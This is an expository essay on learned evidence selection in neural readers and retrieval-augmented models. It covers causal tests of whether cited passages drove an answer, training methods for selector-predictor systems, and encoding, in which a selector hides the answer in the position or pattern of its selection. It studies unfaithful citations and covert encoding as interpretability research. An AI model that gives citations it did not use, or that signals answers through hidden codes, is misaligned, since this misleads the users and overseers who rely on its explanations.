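# Learned evidence selection in neural readers, and whether the selected passages cause the answers

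## Readers, selected passages and what it means for one to cause an answer

A neural reader is a neural network that uses a given text to answer a question or assign a label, such as a star rating for a product review. When the answer could be anywhere in a large collection such as Wikipedia, a second program, the retriever, usually searches the collection and passes a handful of passages to the reader. *Towards Universal Dense Retrieval for Open-domain Question Answering* (2021) credits a 2017 system called DrQA with making this division popular. According to *Retrieving and Reading* (2021), a survey of the field, the reader infers the final answer from the documents it receives. Retrieval-augmented generation uses the same division, with a large language model as the reader that writes out its answer, often with citations to the passages.

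Many readers return an answer and mark certain words, sentences or passages as evidence for it. The selector chooses this text, called the rationale, and the predictor produces the answer. (Many papers call the selector a "generator" and the predictor an "encoder" or "classifier".) *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) gives an early example in which a beer review is paired with five stars for appearance, and the rationale is the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". The phrase alone cannot show whether it was the reason for the five stars, even though it looks like the reason, because that depends on what happened inside the system.

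### Why systems show their evidence

Lei and colleagues were thinking of fields like medicine, where a prediction can decide a treatment and people need to understand its basis. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) lists three uses for highlighted text. A person may use it to dispute a decision that went against them, by arguing that the model ignored an important paragraph or that the highlighted paragraph supports a different outcome. A developer may use it to debug the model, and needs to know whether the model used the wrong text or drew the wrong conclusion from the right text, since the repairs differ. Someone who does not know the right answer may take the highlights as advice, trusting the model more if it seems to have used sensible text.

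Fact-checking does not require that the selected passage caused the answer. A person who wants to know when a bridge opened can read a reliable passage that gives the year, whatever happened in the network. Causation matters when someone disputes or debugs a decision. If the highlighted paragraph had no influence on the decision, the person disputing it is arguing with the wrong text, and the developer is repairing a part that was not broken.

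Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, worry most about people who rely on AI for information and cannot judge the underlying documents. A citation alone makes an answer more credible to these people, and van Dort and Heuss cite earlier research in which even misleading explanations raised users' trust.

### Three arrangements

Systems differ in when the evidence appears relative to the answer:

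- Evidence first: all the text → selector → rationale → predictor → answer
- Evidence alongside: all the text → one model → answer and evidence together
- Evidence afterwards: the text, or memory alone → model → answer → search for matching text → evidence

The evidence-first arrangement is also called select-then-predict. Given an input *x*, the selector marks each word with a one or a zero, and the system blanks the words marked zero, so the predictor receives only the words marked one. In symbols, answer = predictor(selector(*x*) ⊙ *x*), where ⊙ is the blanking operation.

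Some models produce the evidence alongside the answer, as when a language model writes a citation marker after each claim. Such a model has read all the passages, and the citation is just more output. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that these citations may reflect how the model reached its answer, but that the design doesn't guarantee it. In the one model that van Dort and Heuss analyzed, the citation could come from a process running in parallel with the one that produced the answer.

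Systems that look for evidence after answering commonly work in one of two ways. In one, the model answers from memory and the system then searches for support. In the other, the model reads retrieved documents before it answers, but the citations come from a second, independent search. Wallat and colleagues call both unfaithful by design. That seems right about the method, though a second search can still happen to find a passage that the model used.

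On the screen the three can look identical: an answer, with a passage beside it.

### The bridge

Suppose someone asks when a bridge opened, and the retriever supplies four passages. Passages A and B both give the year 1931. Passage C names the designer but gives no date, and passage D is irrelevant. The model may also have the date in its parametric memory, which is what it knows from training rather than from the supplied text. It outputs "1931, from A".

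A correct answer next to a supporting passage is weak evidence that the passage mattered, because the reader may have answered from memory. A large language model might well produce 1931 with only passage D in front of it. *Towards Universal Dense Retrieval for Open-domain Question Answering* treats retrieval as a strict upper limit on the whole system's accuracy, on the ground that a reader with only irrelevant passages cannot answer correctly. This holds for a reader with no knowledge of its own, and in 2021 it was still natural to leave memory out.

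### Cause as the result of an intervention

A passage caused an answer if changing the passage and nothing else would have changed the answer. This idea comes from philosophers' manipulability theories of causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates it with a barometer. The reading predicts storms because both depend on air pressure, but it doesn't cause them, since moving the dial by hand doesn't change the weather.

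Y(*a*, *r*) is the answer a reader produces when passage A has the content *a* and everything else (the question, the other passages, the instructions and the model's weights) is *r*. A's content made a difference, compared with an alternative content *a′*, if Y(*a′*, *r*) differs from Y(*a*, *r*).

The choice of *a′* matters. If *a′* were A with an added sentence telling the model to answer "1900", the answer might change, but that would only show that A can influence the model. To test whether the date in A affected the answer, the natural choice of *a′* is the same passage with a different date or no date.

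The change must also be what the literature calls surgical, meaning that it affects the outcome only through the thing being tested. A drug trial fails this condition when patients recover because they swallowed a pill, regardless of what it contained. Deleting passage A has a similar flaw because it shortens the input and moves B to first place, and either effect could alter the answer regardless of the date. Changing 1931 to 1913 avoids this problem because it keeps the length and order the same.

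Readers are unusually good subjects for this kind of experiment because anyone with access to the model can run it twice on inputs that differ in a single word. But language models often pick their words partly at random, so the same input can give different answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes how the philosopher David Lewis handled events that involve chance. On his account, one event depends causally on another if its chance would have been much lower without the other. If the model answered 1931 in 95 runs out of 100 with A and in 40 out of 100 without it, A would count as a cause, even though the model can also answer 1931 without it.

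Redundancy is another problem for the simple definition, and it occurs in the bridge example. Suppose the model would answer 1931 from either A or B. Removing either passage changes nothing, because the other remains. By the simple definition neither is a cause, yet together they plainly produced the answer. Philosophers illustrate the same problem with a forest fire that lightning and an arsonist start at once, each enough to burn the forest down. The original Halpern-Pearl definition of causation and its first update counted each as a cause. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) counts only the two taken together. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) follows the 2015 definition and assigns half the responsibility to each.

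Treating the passages as a set is useful for testing readers because it means changing A and B together. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) do this in *Cited but Unused*. They replace a value in every retrieved passage that contains it, ask the question again, and see whether the new answer follows the passages or repeats the old value. This shows whether the answer came from the passages as a group or from the model's memory, but not which passage supplied it.

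Backup causes are harder still. In the standard philosophical example, one assassin shoots while a second stands ready but doesn't fire. The first killed the victim, although the victim would have died anyway. A model might likewise take its date from A and use B only if A were missing. Geneticists face the same problem when one gene can take over from another, so they switch off the backup before varying the gene they are studying. The equivalent test for a reader is to remove B and then edit A. This shows that A can supply the date without B, which is slightly weaker than showing that A supplied it in the original run. Wallat and colleagues allow for such cases. When the relevant information in a cited document changes, they expect a faithful model either to produce a different statement or to reach the same one by another route, such as other evidence or memory.

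### Support, plausibility and human agreement

Faithfulness is how accurately the selected evidence reflects what produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the evidence looks to people. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who is weighing a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the explanation shows how the model reached it.

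A passage can support an answer without causing it. It supports the answer if the answer follows from what the passage states, and a citation to such a passage is correct. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model that learned in training that Berlin is Germany's capital cites a document that says so. The citation is correct even though the document did not affect the answer. They call this post-rationalization, and they require both support and causal influence for a citation to be faithful.

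*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) explains why showing that a source supports an answer does not show that it caused the answer. If a different model produced the same sentence, the same sources would corroborate it, but influence depends on the particular model. The paper defines influence for training documents, by asking what a model trained without the document would have done, but the distinction also applies to retrieved passages. A passage can also cause an answer without supporting it. Passage C gives no date, but the designer's name in it might lead the model to recall "1931" from memory.

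It is easy to construct highlights that are plausible but played no part in causing the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People who work with it make better decisions because the better-looking highlights accompany the correct answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decides. So a user study in which people do better with explanations can show that a product is useful without providing any evidence that the explanations are faithful.

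Agreement with human annotators similarly fails to show that a selected passage caused the answer, because annotators mark the text that ought to settle the question, whether or not the model used it. Suppose they mark passage A as the evidence for the answer 1931, and a selector trained on such marks always picks A, while a separate component answers from memory. The selector agrees perfectly with the annotators even though A had no effect on the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg add that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because if they understood the model well enough to do so, they would not need the explanation. They also expect no method to be faithful on every input, and call for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no.

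### The paths through a select-then-predict system

Select-then-predict looks like the arrangement that ought to escape all this. The predictor sees only the rationale, and according to Jacovi and Goldberg the literature accepts a rationale as faithful on exactly that ground. But influence can reach the answer along three paths:

- text of the rationale → predictor → answer
- any passage, selected or not → selector → choice of rationale → predictor → answer
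- training → what the predictor already knows → answer

Unselected text has no direct path to the predictor, but it can still affect the answer through the selector, which reads everything. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) illustrates this with a toy model that scores film reviews. If the review contains "very good", the selector passes on only "very" and the model returns the top score of 1. If it contains "not good", the selector passes on "not" and the score is −0.8. In "The movie is very good", the word "good" never reaches the predictor, yet replacing "good" with "long" makes the selector pass on nothing, and the score drops to 0.

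The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes direct causes from total causes. A direct cause makes a difference even when everything else in the system is held fixed, including any intermediate steps. A total cause makes a difference when those steps can change in response. An unselected passage cannot be a direct cause of the answer, because editing it cannot change the answer while the rationale is held fixed. It may still be a total cause, because the edit may change the answer if the selector runs again.

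The same distinction applies to the selected passage. Say the selector passes only A to the predictor, and someone changes the year in A to 1913. If only the predictor runs again on the edited A, it will probably answer 1913. If the whole system runs again, the selector may choose B instead, and the answer stays at 1931. In that case editing A made no difference to the final answer, even though A was the only passage the predictor originally read. Both results are correct, so an experimenter has to state which one a test measures.

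Restricting a predictor to the selected passages does not stop it from using what it learned in training. Lei and colleagues' predictor was trained on beer reviews, so it could not have answered a question about bridges from memory, but a predictor built on a large language model may be able to answer from the question alone.

### What may lie behind "1931, from A"

The table lists six ways the model could produce the same output, and the answer to expect after each of three interventions, assuming the model has no source for the date beyond those in the row.

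| What happened | Delete A | Change A to 1913 | Change A and B to 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model took the date from A and would never have used B | not 1931 | 1913 | 1913 |
| The model took the date from A, with B as a backup | 1931 | 1913 | 1913 |
| A and B both pushed towards 1931, and either was enough | 1931 | could go either way | 1913 |
| The model took the date from B and cited A because it matched | 1931 | 1931 | 1913 |
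| The model took the date from memory and cited A because it matched | 1931 | 1931 | 1931 |
| The designer's name in C brought up the date from memory, and the model cited A because it matched | 1931 | 1931 | 1931 |

Real cases can be mixtures. For example, the date might be stored too weakly in memory to produce an answer without the help of a passage. The last two rows have the same entries in every column, and only changing the designer's name in C would distinguish them. Checking whether A supports the answer can't distinguish any of the six cases, because A contains the year 1931 in all of them.

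## Building a reader that sees only the passages it selects

A predictor that receives only passage A can't copy the date from passage B. The select-then-predict arrangement is appealing because it rules out some explanations of "1931, from A" before anyone runs a test. It is hard to train, however, because standard backpropagation can't pass a gradient through the selector's yes-or-no choices.

### The selector and the predictor

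Lei and colleagues wanted rationales that were short and sufficient, meaning that the predictor should reach nearly the same answer from the selected words as from the whole text. They had no examples of good rationales to train on. Their system had only beer reviews and star ratings, and it had to work out from the ratings which words to select. It handles each review in five steps:

1. The selector reads the review in both directions and gives each word a probability of being kept.
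2. The system draws a one or a zero for each word according to that probability. The ones and zeros form the mask, *M*.
3. The system multiplies the text *X* by the mask to get the rationale, *Z* = *M* ⊙ *X*. Each word is a list of numbers inside the network, so multiplying by zero leaves a row of zeros in its place.
4. The predictor, a second network with its own weights, reads *Z* and outputs a rating.
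5. Training compares this rating with the reviewer's, adds penalties for long or broken-up selections, and adjusts both networks to lower the total.

The simplest version of the selector selects each word independently. Another version uses the words it has already selected to help choose the next, which helps it select phrases.

Training looks for the weights of both networks that minimize this quantity, averaged over the training examples:

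E [ loss(predictor(*M* ⊙ *X*), *Y*) + λ1 · |share selected − *s*| + λ2 · (number of switches in *M*) ]

*Y* is the correct answer, and E stands for the average over the masks the selector might draw. The loss measures how wrong the prediction is. For star ratings, it is the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings. The share selected is the number of ones in the mask divided by its length, and *s* is the share the researchers want. A switch is any place where the mask changes from zero to one or back. The researchers choose λ1 and λ2, which set how much each penalty counts.

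Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) use this form of the penalties in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* and credit it to work from 2019. Lei and colleagues' original length penalty has no target share and increases with every selected word.

### Working out the penalty

If the selector chooses three sentences from a ten-sentence text and *s* = 0.2, the share selected is 0.3, so the length penalty is 0.1λ1 wherever the three sentences are. The second penalty depends on how they are arranged.

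| Sentences selected | Mask | Switches | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 and 6 | 0001110000 | 2 | 0.1λ1 + 2λ2 |
| 2, 5 and 9 | 0100100010 | 6 | 0.1λ1 + 6λ2 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1110000000 | 1 | 0.1λ1 + λ2 |
| none | 0000000000 | 0 | 0.2λ1 |
| all | 1111111111 | 0 | 0.8λ1 |

The penalty for the scattered selection is 4λ2 higher than for the block in the middle, so training favors the scattered selection only if it lowers the prediction loss by more than that. This works well for a beer review, where the remarks about smell usually come together, but less well for a question whose evidence is in three distant sentences. The block at the start has a smaller penalty than the one in the middle only because the beginning of the text doesn't count as a switch.

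Selecting nothing incurs a smaller penalty than selecting the middle block whenever λ2 is more than a twentieth of λ1. Only the prediction loss then prevents an empty selection. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) found that two earlier systems, including Lei and colleagues', tended to select either the whole text or none of it. They also had to search extensively for values of λ1 and λ2 that worked. In their own system, the length penalty is zero until the selection exceeds the target.

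Lei and colleagues tested their system on 994 beer reviews in which people had marked the sentences about each aspect. For appearance, the selector kept 14% of the words, and 96.3% of those were in sentences about appearance. The matching share was 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate (how the beer feels in the mouth). When they instead selected the words with the highest attention weights, which set how much each word counts in a network, the share for appearance was 80.6%.

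These measures track agreement with people, and they are fairly lenient because any word in the right sentence counts as correct. Lei and colleagues also trained on reviews in which the ratings were less closely correlated. People who like a beer's taste tend to like its smell, so a selector could otherwise predict the smell rating from words about taste.

### Why a yes-or-no choice blocks training

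Neural networks learn from gradients. Training calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves the weight in the direction that lowers it. Suppose the selector gives sentence 4 a score of 0.62 and keeps every sentence that scores above 0.5. Raising the score to 0.63 changes nothing because the sentence is already selected, so the gradient is zero. At exactly 0.5 the mask jumps, so the gradient is undefined. *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (Wu, 2022) describes the same problem for any system that picks the highest-scoring option partway through its computation.

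This problem affects only the selector, whose weights receive no gradient. Once the mask has been chosen, the predictor can be trained with ordinary gradients.

Lei and colleagues draw the mask at random, so the average loss changes smoothly with the selector's probabilities. But computing that average exactly means trying every mask. This is manageable for ten sentences, which allow 1,024 masks, but not for the average beer review, which has about 145 words and allows more than 10⁴³.

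**REINFORCE.** Lei and colleagues used a version of this method, which dates from 1992. It draws a few masks and estimates the gradient from them, using the identity

gradient of E[cost] = E[ cost × gradient of log *p*(*M* | *X*) ]

where the cost is the loss plus the penalties, and *p*(*M* | *X*) is the probability that the selector draws the mask *M*. A small example shows what this costs. Say one sentence matters, and the selector keeps it with probability *p*. The cost is 0.2 if it keeps the sentence and 0.8 if it doesn't. The average cost is 0.8 − 0.6*p*, so the true gradient is −0.6, and training should raise *p*.

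At *p* = 0.5, a draw that keeps the sentence gives an estimate of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, and a draw that drops it gives 0.8 × (−2) = −1.6. These average to −0.6, the correct value, so the method is unbiased. But each individual estimate is wrong, and the first would lower *p* even though keeping the sentence was the better choice.

Subtracting a baseline from the cost reduces this noise without adding bias. With a baseline of 0.5, both draws in the example give −0.6. No baseline works this well with 145 words, because the method gets a single cost for the whole mask, which doesn't show which words were responsible. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, note that the variance grows in proportion to the number of choices.

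**Gumbel-softmax**, Jang and colleagues' own method, replaces the firm choice with a nearly firm one during training. It starts from an exact way to sample an option, which is to add random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each option's log-probability and take the option with the highest total. It then replaces the second step with a smooth function that gives every option a fraction. A setting called the temperature controls how close these fractions are to zero and one.

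Suppose the selector gives "keep" a probability of 0.6 and "drop" 0.4, and the two noise values are equal. At a temperature of 10 the word gets a gate of 0.51, at 1 it gets 0.60, and at 0.1 it gets 0.98. The gate multiplies the word, so at high temperatures the predictor receives a scaled-down copy of every word in the text. At low temperatures the gates are close to 0 or 1, but the gradients become noisy again. Jang and colleagues usually start with a high temperature and lower it during training.

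A "straight-through" variant gives the predictor an exact zero or one but computes the gradient as if the gate had been the smooth one. The predictor then never reads a faded word in training, but the gradient is biased because it is computed for a slightly different computation from the one that took place.

Jang and colleagues compared the methods by training a network to predict the bottom half of a handwritten digit from the top half. The error was 72.0 with REINFORCE, 58.5 with Gumbel-softmax and 59.3 with the straight-through variant. These results are about gradients, not about finding evidence in text, but Gumbel-softmax has also become common in rationale systems, and Liu and colleagues describe it as the usual practice.

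In *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019) wanted gates that could be exactly zero and still pass on a gradient. They draw each gate from a smooth distribution between 0 and 1, stretch the range to −0.1 to 1.1, and then set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. With their example settings, about 16% of gates are exactly 0 and 21% are exactly 1.

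The distribution has a simple formula, so the probability that a gate is zero can be computed exactly. Adding up each gate's probability of being nonzero gives the expected length of the selection without sampling. Bastings and colleagues use this to train the model to select a target share of the text, adjusting the penalty weights automatically during training. When they tried the same with REINFORCE, training became unstable and the model sometimes selected every word.

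The drawback is that the remaining 63% of gates in that illustration are between 0 and 1. Training should push gates towards either end of that range, but some can stay in between even in the finished system. A word with such a gate reaches the predictor at reduced strength, and Bastings and colleagues count it as selected.

On the beer reviews, their method did better than their own reimplementation of Lei and colleagues' system. For palate, 89.8% of the words it selected were in the right sentences, compared with 80.5% for the reimplementation. On film-review sentences with five levels of sentiment, it reached 45.8% accuracy using about 40% of the text, compared with 42.2% for REINFORCE and 47.4% for a model that read everything.

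Jain and colleagues later rebuilt both systems on BERT, a 2018 language model that was then the standard starting point for classifiers, and found that the stretched variables did worse than REINFORCE on most of their datasets. They suspect that replacing words with zeros works poorly with such models. So the advantage that Bastings and colleagues measured may depend on the older networks they used.

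### Training the two parts separately

Jain and colleagues avoid the gradient problem by never sending a gradient through the mask. Their method, FRESH, uses three models in turn:

1. A support model reads the full text and learns to predict the label. Its only later use is to score how important each word was, for example by its attention weights or by how strongly the prediction responds to small changes in the word.
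2. An extractor turns the scores into a rationale. It keeps either the highest-scoring words or the unbroken stretch with the highest total. This can be a simple rule or another trained model.
3. A new predictor trains from the beginning on the extracted text and never receives anything else.

Attention weights are a doubtful guide to what a network used, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge, but here they only determine which text is passed to the final predictor. The scores therefore don't have to be a faithful account of the support model. Poor selections make the final predictor worse, but it still sees only the selected text.

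Separate training also avoids interlocking, in which a selector and predictor trained together reinforce a poor choice of evidence. But the extractor then gets no feedback on which text helps the final predictor most.

Jain and colleagues tested FRESH on five English datasets. The table shows F1 scores for the best variant they tried of each system. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and wrongly assigned labels. All the systems used BERT or a closely related model and kept the same share of the text.

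| Dataset and task | Share kept | Full text | FRESH | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST: sentiment of a sentence | 20% | .90 | .81 | .74 | .60 |
| AGNews: topic of a news article | 20% | .94 | .91 | .92 | .77 |
| Evidence Inference: result of a medical trial | 10% | .73 | .68 | .53 | .50 |
| Movies: sentiment of a long review | 30% | .95 | .94 | .87 | – |
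| MultiRC: whether a proposed answer is true | 20% | .68 | .67 | .64 | .44 |

FRESH scores highest on four of the five, though its results are the best of four variants and the others' are the best of two. Its consistency is more convincing. Across five random starting points on SST, it scored between .80 and .82, while Lei and colleagues' method scored between .47 and .84. The older method's best run was slightly better than FRESH's, but training it once could easily produce a useless model.

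Jain and colleagues also asked people to guess the label from the rationale alone. On the film reviews, people were right 92% of the time with unbroken stretches from FRESH, 88% with those from Lei and colleagues' system, and 84% with random stretches of the same length. On MultiRC, they were right 69% of the time with FRESH's rationales, 65% with random stretches, and 87% with evidence that human annotators had marked. A third of a film review is usually enough to tell whether the critic liked the film, so a good score on this test is weak evidence of good selection.

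### One sentence for a fact-check

For a question about a bridge, the natural unit of evidence is a sentence or passage. Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, built a system that predicts its answer from a single sentence. They tested it on a version of FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, in which the model has to decide whether a Wikipedia article supports or refutes a claim.

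Their system splits the article into sentences and runs BERT once for each, giving it the claim and that one sentence. It also runs BERT on the claim alone, in case no sentence is needed. Every run produces a score for "supports" and a score for "refutes", and the higher score is the confidence for that sentence. The system then chooses the sentence with the highest confidence and returns its label, so the same network both selects the evidence and predicts the answer.

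During training, the system computes a separate loss for each sentence instead of making a hard choice between them. It turns the confidences into weights that add up to one, then minimizes the weighted sum of the losses. Suppose the claim is that a bridge opened in 1931, and only the first of the article's three sentences gives the date. Leaving out the run on the claim alone for simplicity, the loss might be 0.1 for the first sentence and 0.7 for each of the others, since without the date the model can only guess. If the confidences are equal, the weighted loss is 0.5. If they are 4, 1 and 0, the first sentence gets 94% of the weight and the loss drops to 0.14. The system can therefore lower its loss by being confident about informative sentences and unsure about the rest.

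Glockner and colleagues explain that the weights must sum to one because otherwise the model could reduce its loss without limit by giving every sentence a very negative confidence.

This system got 90.1% of the labels right, compared with 90.2% for a standard BERT model that read the whole article. This version learned only from the labels, though selectors can also learn from sentences that people have marked or from another model's selections. In 72.2% of cases, it got the label right and also chose evidence that the annotators had marked as sufficient. The true figure may be higher, because FEVER's annotators didn't mark every sentence that would have been enough.

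Reading sentences in isolation can leave their meaning unclear, a problem that accuracy on FEVER doesn't reveal. "It opened in 1931" means little if the bridge's name is in the sentence before. Glockner and colleagues therefore recommend showing people the chosen sentence in its original context, even though the model didn't use that context.

### What "faithful by construction" guarantees

The phrase "faithful by construction" comes from Jain and colleagues. It means that once the selection is fixed, unselected text contributes nothing to the predictor's computation. The way the parts are connected guarantees this, so no test is needed.

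To prove this, let *X* and *X′* be two texts that have the same words wherever the mask is one and may differ anywhere else. Then *M* ⊙ *X* and *M* ⊙ *X′* are identical, so the predictor does the same computation on both.

The guarantee depends on where the blanking happens. In a network like BERT, each word's internal representation mixes in information from the words around it. If a system read all four passages about the bridge together and then passed on only the representations of the words in A, these could easily contain the date from B. The system therefore has to blank the words before the predictor's network reads anything. The gates for blanked words must also be exactly zero, since a gate of 0.02 still lets some information about the word through. Systems that train with soft gates therefore need to switch to hard ones when they are in use.

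Liu and colleagues say that unselected input is certain to make no contribution to the prediction, a guarantee they call "certification of exclusion." This is true of the predictor once the selection is fixed, but it is too strong a claim for the whole system, because unselected text can still affect the answer by influencing which passages the selector chooses.

The guarantee also does not cover what the predictor can learn from the selection itself. The blanks show where the selector removed words, and *Hide&Seek* (2026) gives a formal argument that a predictor can treat a blank as evidence about the missing word. This makes encoding possible, in which the pattern of the selection conveys the answer.

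In a question-answering system, the predictor always receives the question as well as the selected passages. This matters on FEVER because certain phrases in the claims tend to occur with one label. Glockner and colleagues tested their system on 717 examples that other researchers had designed so that the wording of the claim doesn't reveal the label. Its F1 score was 65.1, compared with 90.1 on the ordinary test set, and standard BERT scored 64.5 on the same 717 examples. The system rarely selected the claim alone as its evidence, so it usually displayed a sentence from the article even though its prediction was probably based partly on the wording of the claim.

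The guarantee also covers only the unselected text, which the predictor can't have used. The predictor may still have ignored some or all of the selected text. Glockner and colleagues point out that their system can't show which words in the chosen sentence mattered. Jain and colleagues say much the same about FRESH, and add that it can't explain why the extractor chose a particular rationale.

### The cost in accuracy

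A predictor that reads less usually makes more mistakes. Jacovi and Goldberg calculated how much the error rose in three systems, each compared with a model of the same design that read the full text. They used published figures where they could and ran the missing experiments themselves.

| Dataset | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, two labels | +22.7% | +3.3% | +90.0% |
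| AGNews | +33.3% | +199.0% | +50.0% |
| IMDB film reviews | +22.2% | +12.6% | +14.7% |
| Evidence Inference | +36.6% | +85.2% | +9.8% |
| MultiRC | +31.4% | +75.0% | 0.0% |
| Movies | +160.0% | – | +20.0% |
| Beer reviews | +37.9% | +13.6% | – |

These are relative increases, so they look large when the original error was small. The 160% increase on Movies corresponds to a fall in F1 from .95 to .87, which raises the error from .05 to .13. The full-text model already performed poorly on MultiRC, where the 75% increase for Bastings and colleagues' method corresponds to a much larger fall in F1, from .68 to .44.

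Jacovi and Goldberg warn that the architectures are not consistent across their table, so it can't show that one method is better than another. The MultiRC row, for example, seems to combine different experiments. Its 75% matches the F1 scores that Jain and colleagues published, but those scores would give an increase of 12.5% for Lei and colleagues' method and about 3% for FRESH, while the table lists 31.4% and zero. The table does support the more general conclusion that selection nearly always lowers accuracy, by amounts that vary widely. All of these figures date from 2020 or earlier and come from models far smaller than current language models.

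Part of the variation comes from how much text the selector may keep. Bastings and colleagues found that allowing longer selections brought the error down towards that of the full-text model. Another part comes from how the evidence is distributed. On FEVER, where one sentence is often enough to decide the answer, Glockner and colleagues' system did almost as well as a model given the full text. On the Movies reviews, the same method got only 60.6% right, against 90.1% for BERT with the full text. A critic may praise the acting for four sentences and then say that the film fails, and no sentence on its own shows which remark determines the overall verdict. The system correctly identified 93% of the negative reviews but only 32% of the positive ones.

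Selection can occasionally improve results by removing distracting text. Lei and colleagues also tried their system on AskUbuntu, a forum for computer questions, to find earlier questions similar to a new one. On a standard measure of search quality, the full body of the question scored 53.0, while a selection of about 12% of the words scored 54.6. But the selector could also take words from the question's title, and the titles alone scored 60.0.

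## Selections that carry the answer instead of the evidence

A predictor can't use text that the selector withholds, but this doesn't mean that the text it receives explains the answer. Papers often make this inference. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025), for example, describes Lei and colleagues' design as "ensuring that the selected words were responsible for the classification." But the selector reads the whole text before it chooses, so it can compute the answer first and then choose words whose position or number signals the answer to the predictor. The words themselves may be irrelevant. This is called encoding, and it can arise without anyone intending it, because training favors any signal that lowers the loss.

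### How a choice of passage can name the answer

Suppose the retriever supplies eight passages about the bridge, and the possible answers are the eight years from 1928 to 1935. The selector reads all the passages and computes that the bridge opened in 1931. Because 1931 is the fourth year in the list, it passes on only the fourth passage, which is about the bridge's paint. The predictor receives that passage in fourth place, with the other seven blank, and outputs 1931 based on the passage's position.

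A choice among eight options carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, exactly enough to identify one of eight answers. Other rules for selecting text can encode an answer in a similar way.

| What the selector may choose | Possible selections | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One of eight passages | 8 | 3 |
| Two of eight passages | 28 | 4.8 |
| Any number of eight passages, including none | 256 | 8 |
| Three neighboring sentences out of ten | 8 | 3 |
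| One word of a 145-word beer review | 145 | 7.2 |

A rating from one to five stars needs only 2.3 bits, so making rationales short and unbroken does not prevent encoding.

For the code to work, the selector must be able to compute the answer from the full text, the predictor must be able to distinguish one selection from another, and both must have learned the same code. Joint training makes the last condition easy to meet because the two networks adapt to each other over thousands of steps.

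In the bridge example, the predictor distinguishes the selections by their position, which the blanks preserve. If the system instead removes the blanks and joins the selected text, the predictor receives a passage about paint with nothing to indicate that it came fourth.

However, dropping the gaps doesn't hide how much text the selector chose. A selector that may pass on any number of the eight passages, from none to all, can send nine different messages through the count alone. Even when the number is fixed, the choice of text can encode the answer. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) describes a selector that outputs a period whenever its prediction is positive and a comma whenever it is negative. The predictor can recover the answer perfectly from that one character, wherever it stood in the text.

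### Recognizing a digit from one pixel

In *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues found encoding in L2X, a 2018 method that trains a selector and a predictor together using a version of Gumbel-softmax. They trained it on MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, and let the selector choose only one of the 784 pixels in each image. L2X classified 96.0% of the digits correctly, compared with 97.8% for a network that received every pixel.

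The brightness of one pixel can't distinguish ten digits nearly that well. The selector had identified the digit, and the predictor inferred it from the pixel's location.

Jethani and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the best solution to the training problem never needs more than one selected feature, where a feature is a single piece of the input, such as a pixel or a word. Their Lemma 1 assumes that:

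- the input fully determines the label;
- there are at least as many features as labels;
- the selector makes a yes-or-no choice for each feature, and the predictor can tell a blank from any real value;
- the penalty increases with every extra feature selected.

In the proof, *D* features give *D* + 1 masks that select at most one feature, including the empty mask. If there are no more than *D* labels, each label can have its own mask. The selector computes the label and outputs its mask, and the predictor looks up the label for that mask. Every prediction is correct, so selecting more features would only increase the penalty. For the digits, there are 785 such masks and ten labels.

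When the input doesn't fully determine the label, the selector can use different masks for different degrees of certainty. There are 307,721 masks of up to two pixels, enough to distinguish very fine degrees.

The lemma shows that the training objective doesn't favor evidence over a code. It describes the best possible solution, which training may not reach. The one selected feature can still be meaningful, because selecting a single word is also optimal when that word settles the label. Penalties with a target share, like the one in the previous section, don't meet the lemma's last condition, so they can make the selector choose more text, but its choice of text can still carry a code.

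### Leaving out what decides which evidence matters

A selector can also pass on real evidence but omit the text that made it relevant. Suppose someone asks when a town's railway bridge opened. One passage states that the old bridge opened in 1931, another that the new bridge opened in 1968, and a third that the railway uses the new bridge. The selector uses the third passage to choose the second, but passes on only the second. The predictor then answers 1968, the date in that passage. Someone who wanted to dispute the answer would not see that it also depended on the passage about the railway.

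Jethani and colleagues' Lemma 2 concerns this kind of omission. In their example, the last of eleven measurements acts as a switch. If it is zero or more, the label depends on measurements 1 to 8, and if it is negative, on measurements 4 to 10. The selector checks the switch and passes the matching group to the predictor. The group already indicates which formula applies, so the predictor doesn't need the switch, and selecting it would only increase the penalty.

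The lemma covers any label that follows from a decision tree in which each leaf uses a different set of features. If the penalty increases with every selected feature, the best selector leaves out the features that only determine which branch to take. To prove this, Jethani and colleagues compare a selector that keeps every feature used along the path through the tree with one that keeps only the features used at the leaf. Both allow the best possible predictions, but the second has the smaller penalty.

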